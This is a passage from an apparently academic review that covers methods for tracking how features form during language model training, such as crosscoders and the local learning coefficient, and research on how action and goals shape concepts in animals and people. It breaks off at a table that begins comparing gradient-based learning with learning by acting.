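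The method relies on activations changing slowly. Xu and colleagues prove that if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough, one training step changes any activation by less than a small amount ε. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the proof guarantees only that an activation changes by less than 1,000ε between them, and a feature could change a lot within that limit.

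In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens, such as "century", were mostly present from the start of training. Features for broader concepts, such as one active for both "authentication" and "getRole()", formed later. Other features kept the same index number but shifted to a different token or concept.

Such a shift is hard to interpret because the network may have changed what it encodes, or the autoencoder may have drifted to a different feature while the network kept the old one. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the second possibility by building sparse features into a model of images and text, without a separate autoencoder. But it reports that the words and images that most strongly activated a feature sometimes changed completely during training, so the same feature number may not refer to the same concept throughout.

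Xu and colleagues also measured how each feature formed without relying on its earlier numbers. They took the inputs that activated the feature most strongly at the end of training and calculated, at every checkpoint,

progress = average similarity among these inputs − average similarity among random inputs

where similarity is the cosine between two inputs' activity. If the chosen inputs' similarity rose from 0.3 to 0.8 while that of random inputs stayed at 0.3, progress would rise from 0 to 0.5. For most features it changed gradually. But the measure starts from the final features and looks backwards, so it cannot find a distinction that the network made early and later dropped, like the class information in Kleinman and colleagues' odd/even classifier.

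### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder takes the activity that the same input produces at several checkpoints and describes all of it with one list of coefficients. In the form used by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*,

f = ReLU( Σ_c E_c x_c + b )

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where x_c is the activity at checkpoint c, and x̂_c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c. The coefficient fᵢ of feature i is the same at all of them, but the direction it adds to the activity, d_{i,c}, can differ. Training minimises

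Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + α Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ‖d_{i,c}‖

The length ‖d_{i,c}‖ is the feature's decoder norm at that checkpoint. If a feature does not help to describe the activity there, any length above zero adds to both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. To compare two checkpoints, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

‖d_{i,2}‖ / (‖d_{i,1}‖ + ‖d_{i,2}‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is specific to the later checkpoint, a value near 0 means it is specific to the earlier one, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

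For example, suppose a crosscoder describes three checkpoints of the mushroom network, with α = 0.4. The crosscoder has a smell feature and a colour feature, each with a coefficient of 1 when its property is present. If a property moves the network's activity by a distance a, a decoder norm of n contributes (a − n)² + 0.4n to the loss. The norm that minimises this loss is a − 0.2, or zero if a is less than 0.2.

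| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell: distance moved | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Smell: decoder norm | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Colour: distance moved | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Colour: decoder norm | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Between the first two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm for smell is 0.30/0.30 = 1, so a researcher would date the feature's appearance to checkpoint 2. Between the second and third, it is 0.90/1.20 = 0.75, because the feature is still growing. For colour, it is 0.5 in both comparisons.

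### When a feature starts to matter

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to study how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They examined versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters each, choosing checkpoints where accuracy or activity changed sharply. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Pythia's accuracy rose from near 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

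A decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present, but not whether it affects the verb. To measure that, they calculated

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

and defined a feature's effect as the increase in m when its coefficient is set to zero. They then replaced the decoder norms in the relative formula with the sizes of these effects. If a feature's effect is 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.3 at the next, for example, its relative effect is 0.75. Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

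In Pythia, the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens included detectors for particular word endings, such as "-ans" and "-ists", and for the word "woman". Broader features, such as one for plural nouns that refer to people, became important by 4 billion tokens. After that, the set of important features continued to change even though accuracy hardly changed. Some features, including one for prepositions, mattered almost only at the last checkpoint.

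In BLOOM, the most important features for different languages overlapped more at the end of training than midway through, especially for languages written in Latin script. A plural feature shared by French and English responds the same way to subjects in both languages, so the model still has to encode the language somewhere to produce a French verb after a French subject.

Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates by removing the ten most important features for each kind of sentence, one at a time. The ratio of the resulting effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the relative effect. Its average correlation with the relative decoder norm was 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, and only 0.32 in one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints. The relative effect should do better here, because it estimates what the removals measure. But the gap shows that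 a feature's decoder norm is an imperfect guide to when the feature matters. The relative effect, however, ignores signs. A feature that raises the chance of the wrong verb at one checkpoint and lowers it equally at the next would score 0.5, as if nothing had changed.

The crosscoder also described the finished model less well than the early checkpoints. Replacing Pythia's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised Pythia's loss by 0.03 nats (natural-log units) after 1 billion training tokens and by 0.54 after 286 billion. The crosscoder's dictionary may therefore be missing some features the finished model used.

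### Before and after step 1,000

Bayazit and colleagues compared two or three checkpoints at a time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints at once, from step 0 to step 143,000. Their crosscoders had up to 98,304 features for a middle layer of Pythia-160M and 32,768 for a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and usually persisted. The directions of most features also turned nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000, then kept turning much more slowly.

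To test whether decoder norms reflect how strongly a feature is present, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict from each checkpoint's activity whether a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using the norm to estimate when features form, although the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself.

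Before step 1,000, the model's loss fell quickly although few new features had formed. Its predictions were approaching unigram and bigram frequencies, as in the n-gram comparisons. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. Within the second phase, simpler features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. However, across 100 features from Pythia-160M, the correlation between when a feature peaked and its complexity, as rated by a language model, was only 0.31.

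Ge and colleagues compare the two phases with the fitting and compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. Their evidence is a measure of how much of the activation space each feature has to itself:

dimensionality of feature i = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here d̂ᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. Two features of length 1 have a dimensionality of 1 each if they are at right angles, and ½ each if they point the same way. The total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point, which suggests that the original features were squeezed together to make room for new ones. This differs from the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby meant, because features can share directions without the layer losing any information about the input.

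They also linked features to behaviour. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns became important earlier in training than features that mark the end of "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted subject-verb agreement, and keeping only those features restored it. Removing or keeping random features had much less effect. On another task, completing a sentence with the right person's name, removing the top features hurt performance but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it, so the crosscoder had found only part of the computation.

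The split near step 1,000 reappeared in two more Pythia models with different random starting weights, and in a version of GPT-2. It also appeared when Ge and colleagues trained the crosscoder on different text or used half as many checkpoints.

### Following the weights

The fourth method applies the same idea to a network's weights. A language model's readout has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The model's score for a token is the dot product of that row, w, with the last hidden state, h. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

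Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A better prediction can therefore come from a change in the hidden state, from a change in the readout, or from both.

To follow the readout through training, He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to its weights across 32 checkpoints. The dictionary encodes each token's rows from all the checkpoints as one list of coefficients, then rebuilds the row at each checkpoint with a separate decoder. A feature here is a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. The method needs no text, only the saved weights. It shows how the readout changes, but it doesn't show which inputs the earlier layers distinguish.

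To find when the readout changed most, He and colleagues combined six measures, such as how far the features' directions turned. In all three Pythia models, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe, it peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training phase. When they shifted the six measures in time independently of one another, the Pythia peaks stood out clearly from the results (p = 0.04 or less), but the OLMo-2 peak did not (p = 0.12).

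The readout also became organised by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, probes could not identify word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the untrained readout, but by step 1,000 they could identify all 35 categories that He and colleagues tested.

A slow readout can make a distinction seem to form later than it does. At training step 1,000, Pythia-1B favoured "is" over "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, it correctly favoured "are". Over a larger set of such sentences, this swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when they first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, so the gain depends on how the axes of the two checkpoints line up.

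Experiments on small models give better evidence. He and colleagues trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the readout. With each fourfold increase in that rate, the typical readout feature peaked earlier, at step 128, then 64, then 32. The model's outputs also took fewer steps to catch up with what a probe could read from its hidden states. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, and the readout makes up a much larger share of these models than of larger ones. Even so, the n-gram comparisons, which used outputs, may partly show when the readout learned to express a distinction that earlier layers already made.

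### Stages without named features

The local learning coefficient can reveal that something has changed without saying which feature changed. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a checkpoint. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If a network had one weight w and a loss of w², the range of acceptable weights would shrink in proportion to ε^(1/2), so λ would be ½. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ would be ¼. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the first range tenfold but the second only about threefold.

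Researchers can't calculate this volume directly for millions of weights, so they move the weights randomly near the checkpoint and estimate λ from how much the loss rises on average. These estimates are approximate because the definition assumes a minimum of the loss, which most checkpoints are not. Researchers repeat this at many checkpoints and look for places where λ levels off or changes direction.

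Hoogland and colleagues used this approach to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the model as first learning common token pairs, then longer patterns, some of which skip tokens. Attention heads that attend to the previous token begin to form in the third stage, and induction heads begin to form in the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues did not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage. They also worked from a finished training run, so the result does not show that the coefficient can predict a stage.

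The coefficient can't show whether a network matches its task, because it can be the same whether or not the hidden layer makes an excess distinction. The earlier linear networks A and B both output x₁, but A's hidden layer ignores x₂, while B's encodes it strongly. Although each network has six weights, the loss depends only on two combinations of them, the amounts by which the output multiplies x₁ and x₂. The loss tightly constrains both combinations, and each adds ½ to the coefficient, so λ = 1 in both networks.

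### False births and false changes

A crosscoder can make a feature seem to form later than it did. In the table of three checkpoints, smell already moved the activity by 0.15 at checkpoint 1, but the penalty reduced its decoder norm there to zero. The resulting relative norm of 1 implies that smell was absent at checkpoint 1, although a probe might have found it. Without the penalty, the relative norm would have been 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. Ge and colleagues reduced this shrinkage by using a penalty that levels off for strong contributions, but their crosscoder also switches a feature off at checkpoints where its contribution is below a threshold, so it can still miss weak early versions of a feature.

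One concept can also split into several features that appear to replace each other during training. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to repeated passages of text. Each appeared suddenly, lasted for a different part of training, and then suddenly disappeared. As they enlarged the dictionary from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the concept split into more and more features, although almost exactly one of them was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. A researcher counting the births and deaths of features would have reported several events for what may be a single, slowly changing feature. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and found them mainly among features that are active very often.

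Missing checkpoints also limit what these methods can show. Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to 1,000 and then to 2,000, when much of the change occurs, so researchers cannot tell whether features that appear within one of these gaps form together or one after another. Ge and colleagues could not look for the same transition in OLMo or BLOOM because neither has early enough checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints can also change which kinds of features a dictionary finds. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, compared with only 0.02% in a dictionary that left out the checkpoints before step 256.

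A change in a feature's direction is also easy to mistake for a change in its concept. Suppose one unit of the mushroom network codes for smell at one checkpoint, a different unit does at the next, and the readout changes to match. The direction has turned by 90 degrees, but the network still separates the same mushrooms. The sharp turn that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000 could partly be a change in direction without a change in concept.

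Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined changes in features' activity and direction separately. They trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, matched features by when they were active, and selected about 50 in each model that persisted through most of training. By step 1,000, the pattern of inputs that activated these features was already close to its final form, while their directions were still almost unrelated to their final ones. Part of this contrast comes from the selection, which required a feature's activity to stay similar from checkpoint to checkpoint but did not require the same of its direction.

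Stecher and colleagues also removed all the persistent features at once. In the smaller model, this raised the loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for removing a similar group of less persistent features, but the margins of error overlapped. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 nats compared with 0.14. Persistent features therefore seem to matter more than similar but less persistent ones.

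### A protocol for a task with a known partition

In natural text, no one can check whether a tracked feature marks a distinction that the task requires. A small task with a known partition, such as addition modulo 113, would make this check possible.

Researchers would save checkpoints from step 0 onward, including many from early in training, and measure both kinds of mismatch at each. To measure merging errors, they would train a small decoder to predict a + b from the hidden layer. If it extracted all 6.8 bits needed to identify one of the 113 sums, the layer would have no merging errors. They would train a second decoder to predict a − b, which identifies the pair among pairs with the same sum. Any information it extracted would be an excess distinction. The second decoder should also receive the correct sum, because without it a layer that encoded only a would provide no information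 about a − b. Kleinman and colleagues used a very similar method on image classifiers and the checkerboard task, but they did not follow individual features.

Other studies have followed known categories through training without this pair of measures. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) saved 150 checkpoints of a transformer as it learned an artificial grammar with three levels of word category. In plots of the word codes, the broadest categories separated first and the narrowest last, at step 134,000. The plots do not show whether the model's output depends on the categories. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025) divided a model's accuracy into separate skills and found that the model first narrowed down the possible answers and then learned the exact one. Accuracy does not show how the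 hidden layers encode the categories.

The next step would be to train a crosscoder on the same checkpoints and calculate merging errors and excess distinctions for its features as well as for the raw activity. Suppose "smell and spots" and "smell without spots" features replaced a "smell" feature in the mushroom network. If the network's activity had stayed the same, the new distinction would exist only in the crosscoder. Researchers would then swap the tracked features between inputs, within and across cells, at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues removed features at many checkpoints, but they studied natural language. Beckmann and colleagues swapped position codes in a task with known states, but only in a finished network.

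Finally, researchers should repeat the whole procedure on several networks with different starting weights and compare every result with the untrained network. Ge and colleagues did both for Pythia-160M. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders from three random starts, which tests whether the results depend on the crosscoder's starting weights but not whether they depend on the network's. In modular addition, different networks may use different frequencies, so researchers should check whether the networks group the same pairs, not whether their features look alike.

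None of these studies has combined all the steps. Combining them on modular addition would also test whether the crosscoder dates features correctly. Nanda and colleagues' network began to depend on its five frequencies thousands of epochs before its accuracy on new pairs jumped, so a crosscoder that dated those features to the jump would be wrong.

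## How does practical action shape the concepts of organisms?

Engineers choose a network's objective, which determines the distinctions the network needs. Nobody chooses an objective for a tick or a child, but animals still do better or worse depending on which things they treat alike. The idea of a task partition therefore applies fairly directly to animals. Two things belong in the same cell for an animal when the same action serves it best with both.

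Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long claimed that organisms group things in roughly this way, by what they can do with them.

### What a thing is good for

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word Umwelt ("surrounding world") to mean the world as a particular animal perceives it and acts in it. His best-known example is a tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off from their skin. The tick then drops and uses touch and warmth to find a place to feed. A deer, a dog and a forester are all the same kind of thing to a tick. A zoologist would separate them, but merging them is not an error by the standard of the tick's needs, because the same action works on all three.

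The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordance" for what a thing offers an animal. An adult can sit on a firm surface at knee height, but the same surface may be too high for a child, so an affordance depends on both the object and the animal. Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without first working out what the object is. This is a stronger claim, because someone can accept that a tree stump affords sitting but think that people infer this from its shape and size.

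The American pragmatists had made a similar point about concepts. Charles Sanders Peirce held that a concept's meaning lies in the practical effects we expect its object to have. William James argued that even the essence of a thing depends on our purposes. While he was writing, he said, his paper was essentially a surface for ink, but if he needed a fire and had nothing else to burn, it would be essentially fuel.

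Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023), in *Conceptualization for intended action*, turn this tradition into a step-by-step model. They compare concepts to handles, which let us direct an action at a whole set of similar things. They start from conceptual spaces theory, which treats each quality, such as colour or size, as a dimension of a space and each concept as a region of that space. In their version the dimensions aren't given in advance. A person picks them one at a time to suit an intention, in a loop of four steps:

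1. The person forms an intention and attends to a concept that seems relevant. A forager who wants dinner might start with "mushroom".
2. The person estimates from experience whether the concept is precise enough for the goal and, if not, which quality would divide it most usefully. The forager chooses smell.
3. The person applies the division and acts on it, in this case by picking only odourless mushrooms.
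4. If the action succeeds, the person keeps the division. If it fails, the person may revise it, sometimes along with the broader concepts above it.

Kaipainen and Hautamäki had earlier proposed a measure for the second step, which scores how little a quality Q repeats what other qualities Qᵢ already convey:

non-redundancy of Q = 1 − max corr(Q, Qᵢ)

For example, dividing affluent people by wealth adds almost nothing, whereas dividing them by how long their families have had money adds something. The formula should ignore the correlation's sign, because a quality that always falls when another rises is as redundant as one that always rises with it. Another measure gives higher scores to qualities whose values fall into clearly separated groups.

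Neither measure depends on the goal. In the earlier example of eight mushrooms, smell, spots and colour vary independently, and each has two distinct values. All three get perfect scores on both measures, although only smell indicates poison. The model therefore relies on the forager's experience to determine which of them is useful. Kaipainen and colleagues present no experiment, and they say no version of conceptual spaces theory is yet testable as a whole. They hope a more detailed account will be easier to prove wrong.

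"Action" here can mean evolution, learning from consequences, or actively choosing what to perceive. Ticks today drop at the smell of butyric acid without having to learn it, because ticks that did so in the past left more offspring. A forager learns from consequences by changing a concept after a bad meal. An animal chooses what to perceive when it walks around an object or sniffs it. Evidence for one of these processes need not support the others, because they can occur separately. For example, a person sitting still can learn from rewards without choosing what to look at, and a museum visitor can explore without any reward.

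### Categories made for a goal

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied groups that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. That group might include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, which have little else in common. Such groups cut across the way properties cluster in the world, where a dog shares far more with other mammals than with a stereo.

In one experiment, 24 students tried to name the category that four items belonged to. One set was "get involved in local politics", "get rich", "have a garage sale" and "go to school", and its category was "ways to make friends". Half of the students first read a short story that didn't name the category. For this set, the story was about a man who had moved to California and had no friends. The 12 students who read no story typically proposed almost six different categories between them for a set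 like this, while the 12 who read one proposed about two.

This experiment, which supplies the first two rows of the table below, and several others also compared ad hoc categories with common ones, such as fruit and birds:

| Measure | Ad hoc | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of naming the category without a story (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Ease of naming it with a story (1 to 7) | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Agreement on how typical each member is (1 = complete) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
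| Different examples among 80 answers | 37 | 20 |
| Categories remembered, out of 12 | 7.3 | 9.4 |

Students agreed at least as much about which members were typical of ad hoc categories as they did for common ones. But they had no ready-made list of an ad hoc category's members in memory, so the examples they gave varied more. Students who studied words grouped by ad hoc category later remembered words from no more groups than students who studied words grouped at random.

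The typicality result is weaker evidence about goals than it looks, because several of the categories compared, such as "things that have a smell" and "things that can float", are merely unusual and serve no particular goal. The experiment with stories is better evidence because it kept the items the same and only added or left out the goal, though the students only read about someone else's goal. It shows that thinking about a goal can create a category on the spot, without evolution, reward or exploration having already shaped it.

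### Tree experts

People who pursue the same goals for years might form more lasting categories. Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked three kinds of tree expert to sort the same trees into groups. Landscapers grouped the trees largely by their uses in a landscape. Taxonomists and parks maintenance workers relied more on the trees' form, but differed from each other in how much weight they gave particular features.

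*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) reports how taxonomists, landscapers and maintenance workers, all with at least ten years' experience with trees, reasoned about tree diseases. In one question, disease A affected the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, disease B affected the white birch and the river birch, and participants had to choose which disease would probably affect more other kinds of tree. A pine and a willow differ more than two birches do, so a disease that infects both might seem likely to infect many others. Taxonomists chose the disease affecting the more varied pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71%, and maintenance workers 27%, where guessing would give 50%.

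Maintenance workers gave sensible reasons for their answers, often arguing that birches catch diseases easily and are widely planted, so a disease of birches would have more chances to spread. Their work is largely removing diseased trees, planting new ones, and pruning and treating the rest.

The Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala, reasoned similarly about mammals. They chose the more varied pair 35% of the time, compared with 96% for students in Michigan. One woman thought a disease shared by rats and mice would spread further than one shared by tapirs and squirrels, because tapirs and squirrels had probably caught theirs from a bat's bite. The Itzaj did understand the value of a varied sample. When they imagined checking several bags of corn by looking at two cobs, they preferred one cob from each of two bags.

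These comparisons can't show that the work itself caused the differences, because nobody assigned the jobs at random. Taxonomists and landscapers generally had more formal education than maintenance workers, for example. Medin and colleagues also found that the landscapers' use-based groups did not carry over into their reasoning, which complicates the claim that use determines concepts. A person can apparently group trees by use for one purpose and by kind for another.

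Experience can also change which members of an ordinary category seem to be the best examples. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each one was. Neither group rated the average trees as the best examples, and experts favoured tall ones. A tall tree may be closer to an ideal tree than an average tree is.

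### Learning from consequences

In the experiments on goals and jobs, people could build the categories from properties they already perceived. Training may also change what an animal perceives. In *The development of features in object concepts*, Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) distinguish between giving an existing feature more weight and creating a new one.

The older evidence is mostly about how much weight organisms give to different features. In a 1949 experiment by Lawrence, rats learned to choose between rough and smooth surfaces for a reward. They then learned a new task, going left for one texture and right for the other, faster than rats that had first learned to tell black from white. The trained rats may simply have learned to pay attention to texture.

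Goldstone trained people to sort squares by size or by brightness, then asked them whether two squares were the same. People who had sorted by size judged size differences more accurately than untrained people, especially at the boundary between the two categories. They also improved at distinguishing sizes within a category, so learning a distinction that a task requires can also improve people's ability to make distinctions it doesn't require.

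The best evidence that people form new features when they learn categories comes from Schyns and Murphy's experiments with computer-generated "Martian rocks". Each rock was a lumpy shape with no obvious parts, and before learning the categories, people disagreed about how to divide it. All the rocks in a category shared the same few adjoining lumps, and the rest of each rock's shape was random. After learning the categories, people tended to outline the shared lumps as parts, even where the surface geometry suggested other divisions. Schyns and colleagues argue that people could hardly have had a feature for every such combination of lumps before training, so the training must have created some.

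However, outlining is deliberate, so people may outline a part because they know it matters, even if the rock looks the same to them as before. Schyns and colleagues accept that the method is open to such influences. They also describe experiments in which people got better at telling doodles apart just by seeing them repeatedly, with no feedback, so some perceptual learning doesn't require consequences.

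Rewards can lead an animal to form a category it would otherwise never need. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) mentions pigeons that were rewarded with food and learned to detect cancerous tissue in images about as well as human pathologists.

Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2001) looked for such a category in the brain. They used a computer to blend pictures of cats and dogs in different proportions, and rewarded monkeys for correctly reporting whether two pictures in a row belonged to the same category. A picture counted as a cat if it was more than half cat. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responded similarly to pictures on the same side of this boundary and differently to pictures on opposite sides. This held even when pictures on opposite sides looked more alike than pictures on the same side. The researchers then retrained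 one monkey to divide the same pictures along new boundaries, and its neurons came to reflect the new categories instead of the old ones.

The reward can explain the new grouping, but the pictures' appearance cannot, because the pictures did not change. The recordings show that the neurons distinguished the categories, but it would take an intervention to show that the monkeys needed those neurons to answer.

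### Choosing what to perceive

Hampton describes experiments, reported by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin in 1956, in which students, unlike the monkeys, could choose their examples. The students saw 81 figures that varied in four ways, with three possible values for each. The researchers told them that one figure belonged to class A, and the students then picked other figures to ask about until they found the rule.

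Suppose the rule is that certain features must all be present. A student who changes one feature of the known example learns for certain whether that feature matters, so four questions are enough to find the whole rule. Only 8 of the other 80 figures differ from the example in exactly one feature, so a student who saw figures in random order would get such a clear test about one time in ten. Both students could eventually learn the same concept, but choosing the questions makes it faster. Some students took a risk and changed two features at once, which rules out both if the answer is yes but leaves them unsure which one matters if it is no.

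Held and Hein (1963) tested whether an animal's own movement matters for vision. They raised pairs of kittens in darkness except during sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other kitten around in a basket, so the two had very similar views. The walking kittens later stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under glass. The carried kittens did not do so reliably, though they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light.

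The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. It is much weaker evidence about concepts, because none of the tests required the kittens to group anything. The passive kittens may have seen the drop clearly without having learned how to respond to it. Unlike the passive kittens, the active ones both controlled what they saw and experienced the results of their own steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of active choice from that of learning by consequences.

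### Categories that people share

Atran, Medin and Ross write in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that anthropological research suggests all societies classify plants and animals in similar ways. This is evidence that action does not completely shape these categories, because if it did, people with very different lives should classify organisms very differently.

Coley and colleagues compared the Itzaj with students at Northwestern University, near Chicago. They asked, for example, how likely it is that all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout have it. Both groups generalised confidently to categories like trout or oak, but much less confidently to broader ones like fish or tree. Their confidence dropped above the same level of category, even though the Itzaj know the forest well and the students knew very little about nature.

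Coley and colleagues suggest that the students learned this expectation from language. The name "red oak" marks red oaks as a kind of oak, while "oak" is a separate name, and having its own name might signal that oaks share important properties. Atran, Estin and colleagues argue that people expect such categories to have a hidden essence, partly independently of experience, and that this expectation may be an evolutionary adaptation. If so, the categories did not come from each person's own actions, though they might have come from what people's ancestors did over evolutionary time.

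Infants raise a similar problem. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) showed photographs of cats to infants three to four months old. The infants then looked longer at a dog than at a new cat, so they had noticed some difference between the two kinds. They could not yet crawl, and nobody had rewarded them for telling cats from dogs. (They could move their eyes, so the experiment does not rule out a role for choosing where to look.)

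A simpler explanation for both findings is that the world already contains clusters of properties. *Objects, parts and categories* (Tversky and Hemenway) notes that animals with beaks also tend to have wings, fly and build nests. Anyone who notices these correlations will arrive at something like the category of birds, whatever their purposes. *Are There Kinds of Concepts?* (Medin, Lynch and Solomon, 2000) describes a theory that nouns typically name such clusters, while verbs name relations between things. That would explain why noun meanings vary less across languages than verb meanings do.

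In *Linguistic categories and their utilities*, Enfield (2008) calls the two sides of this debate utilitarian and intellectualist. A category that follows the clusters is useful for many purposes at once, so the clusters do not refute the utilitarian view. People who hunt birds, collect eggs or protect crops can all use the category of birds, while "things to save from a fire" is useful for little else. People with different goals could therefore share a category because it serves all of them.

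How much use shapes a concept may also depend on the kind of thing. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Barton and Komatsu in which people were more reluctant to call something a tyre if it could not roll than if it was not made of rubber. For a goat, altered chromosomes mattered more than being unable to give milk. But Malt and Johnson found that physical features influenced people's judgements about artefacts more than function did.

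### Does selection favour truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that when evolution tunes perception to useful actions, it generally does not make perception accurate. He compares perceptions to the icons on a computer desktop, which help us use the computer but look nothing like its circuits.

In a simple example, an animal needs some salt but is harmed by too much. A patch of ground holds 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt with equal probability, and the animal can distinguish only two kinds of patch.

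| Units of salt | Benefit | Accurate order | Tuned to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Low | Bad |
| 2 | 10 | Low | Good |
| 3 | 10 | High | Good |
| 4 | 0 | High | Bad |

An animal that perceives "low" and "high" gets an average of 5 from either kind of patch, so its perception doesn't help it choose. An animal that perceives "good" and "bad" can choose between two patches and get the full benefit whenever at least one is good, which happens three quarters of the time, so it averages 7.5. This second animal perceives the smallest and largest amounts as the same and so loses their order, but it would leave more offspring. Hoffman and his colleagues simulated contests broadly like this one and found that perceptual strategies tuned to the benefit often drove accurate ones to extinction.

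The result depends partly on the animal having only two signals. An animal that could distinguish all four amounts, and had learned their benefits, would also average 7.5. Distinguishing all four is worse only if it takes too many resources or uses up signals that the animal needs for something else.

The result also depends on the animal having a single need. Suppose it sometimes wants to store salt, and only patches with 3 or 4 units are worth the trip. It now has to tell 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, as well as good from bad, and these two distinctions together separate all four amounts. An animal with many needs that change over time may therefore do best if its perception preserves much of the world's structure. This is one of the main objections raised by Hoffman's critics.

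They also object that a perception can be selective without being false. "Good" in the table reliably means 2 or 3 units of salt. This grouping is strange, but it still gives accurate information about the amount.

Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. We know about evolution from fossils, animals and experiments, all of which we perceive, so if perception does not reveal the world, it is unclear why we should trust the theory of evolution. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract logic of selection, which applies to anything that varies and reproduces, and that his argument does not cast doubt on logic or mathematics. But the salt example shows that his conclusion also depends on what benefits real animals get from their perceptions, how many needs they have and what resources accurate perception requires. These are facts about the world that we cannot derive from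 the logic of selection alone.

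## Where does gradient-based learning differ from learning by acting, and what follows?

A forager and an image classifier can both learn to tell poisonous mushrooms from harmless ones. The classifier learns from photographs that people have chosen and labelled. The forager chooses which mushrooms to pick up, smell and taste, and a mistake can make her ill.

A system can learn both by gradient descent and by acting, because gradient descent is a way of changing a network's weights, while acting is a way of getting data and feedback. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. If the agent is a neural network, it usually makes those changes by gradient descent. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning after training them to predict text.

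### Five points of difference

| | Network trained on fixed data | Reinforcement learning agent | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | Engineers | Engineers, through the reward | Evolution, through bodily needs |
| Who chooses the data? | Engineers | Partly the agent | Partly the animal |
| What is the feedback about? | The right output | The action taken | The action taken |
| How many tasks share one network? | One or many | Often one | Many |
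| What does a mistake cost? | A higher loss | A lower reward | Energy, injury or death |

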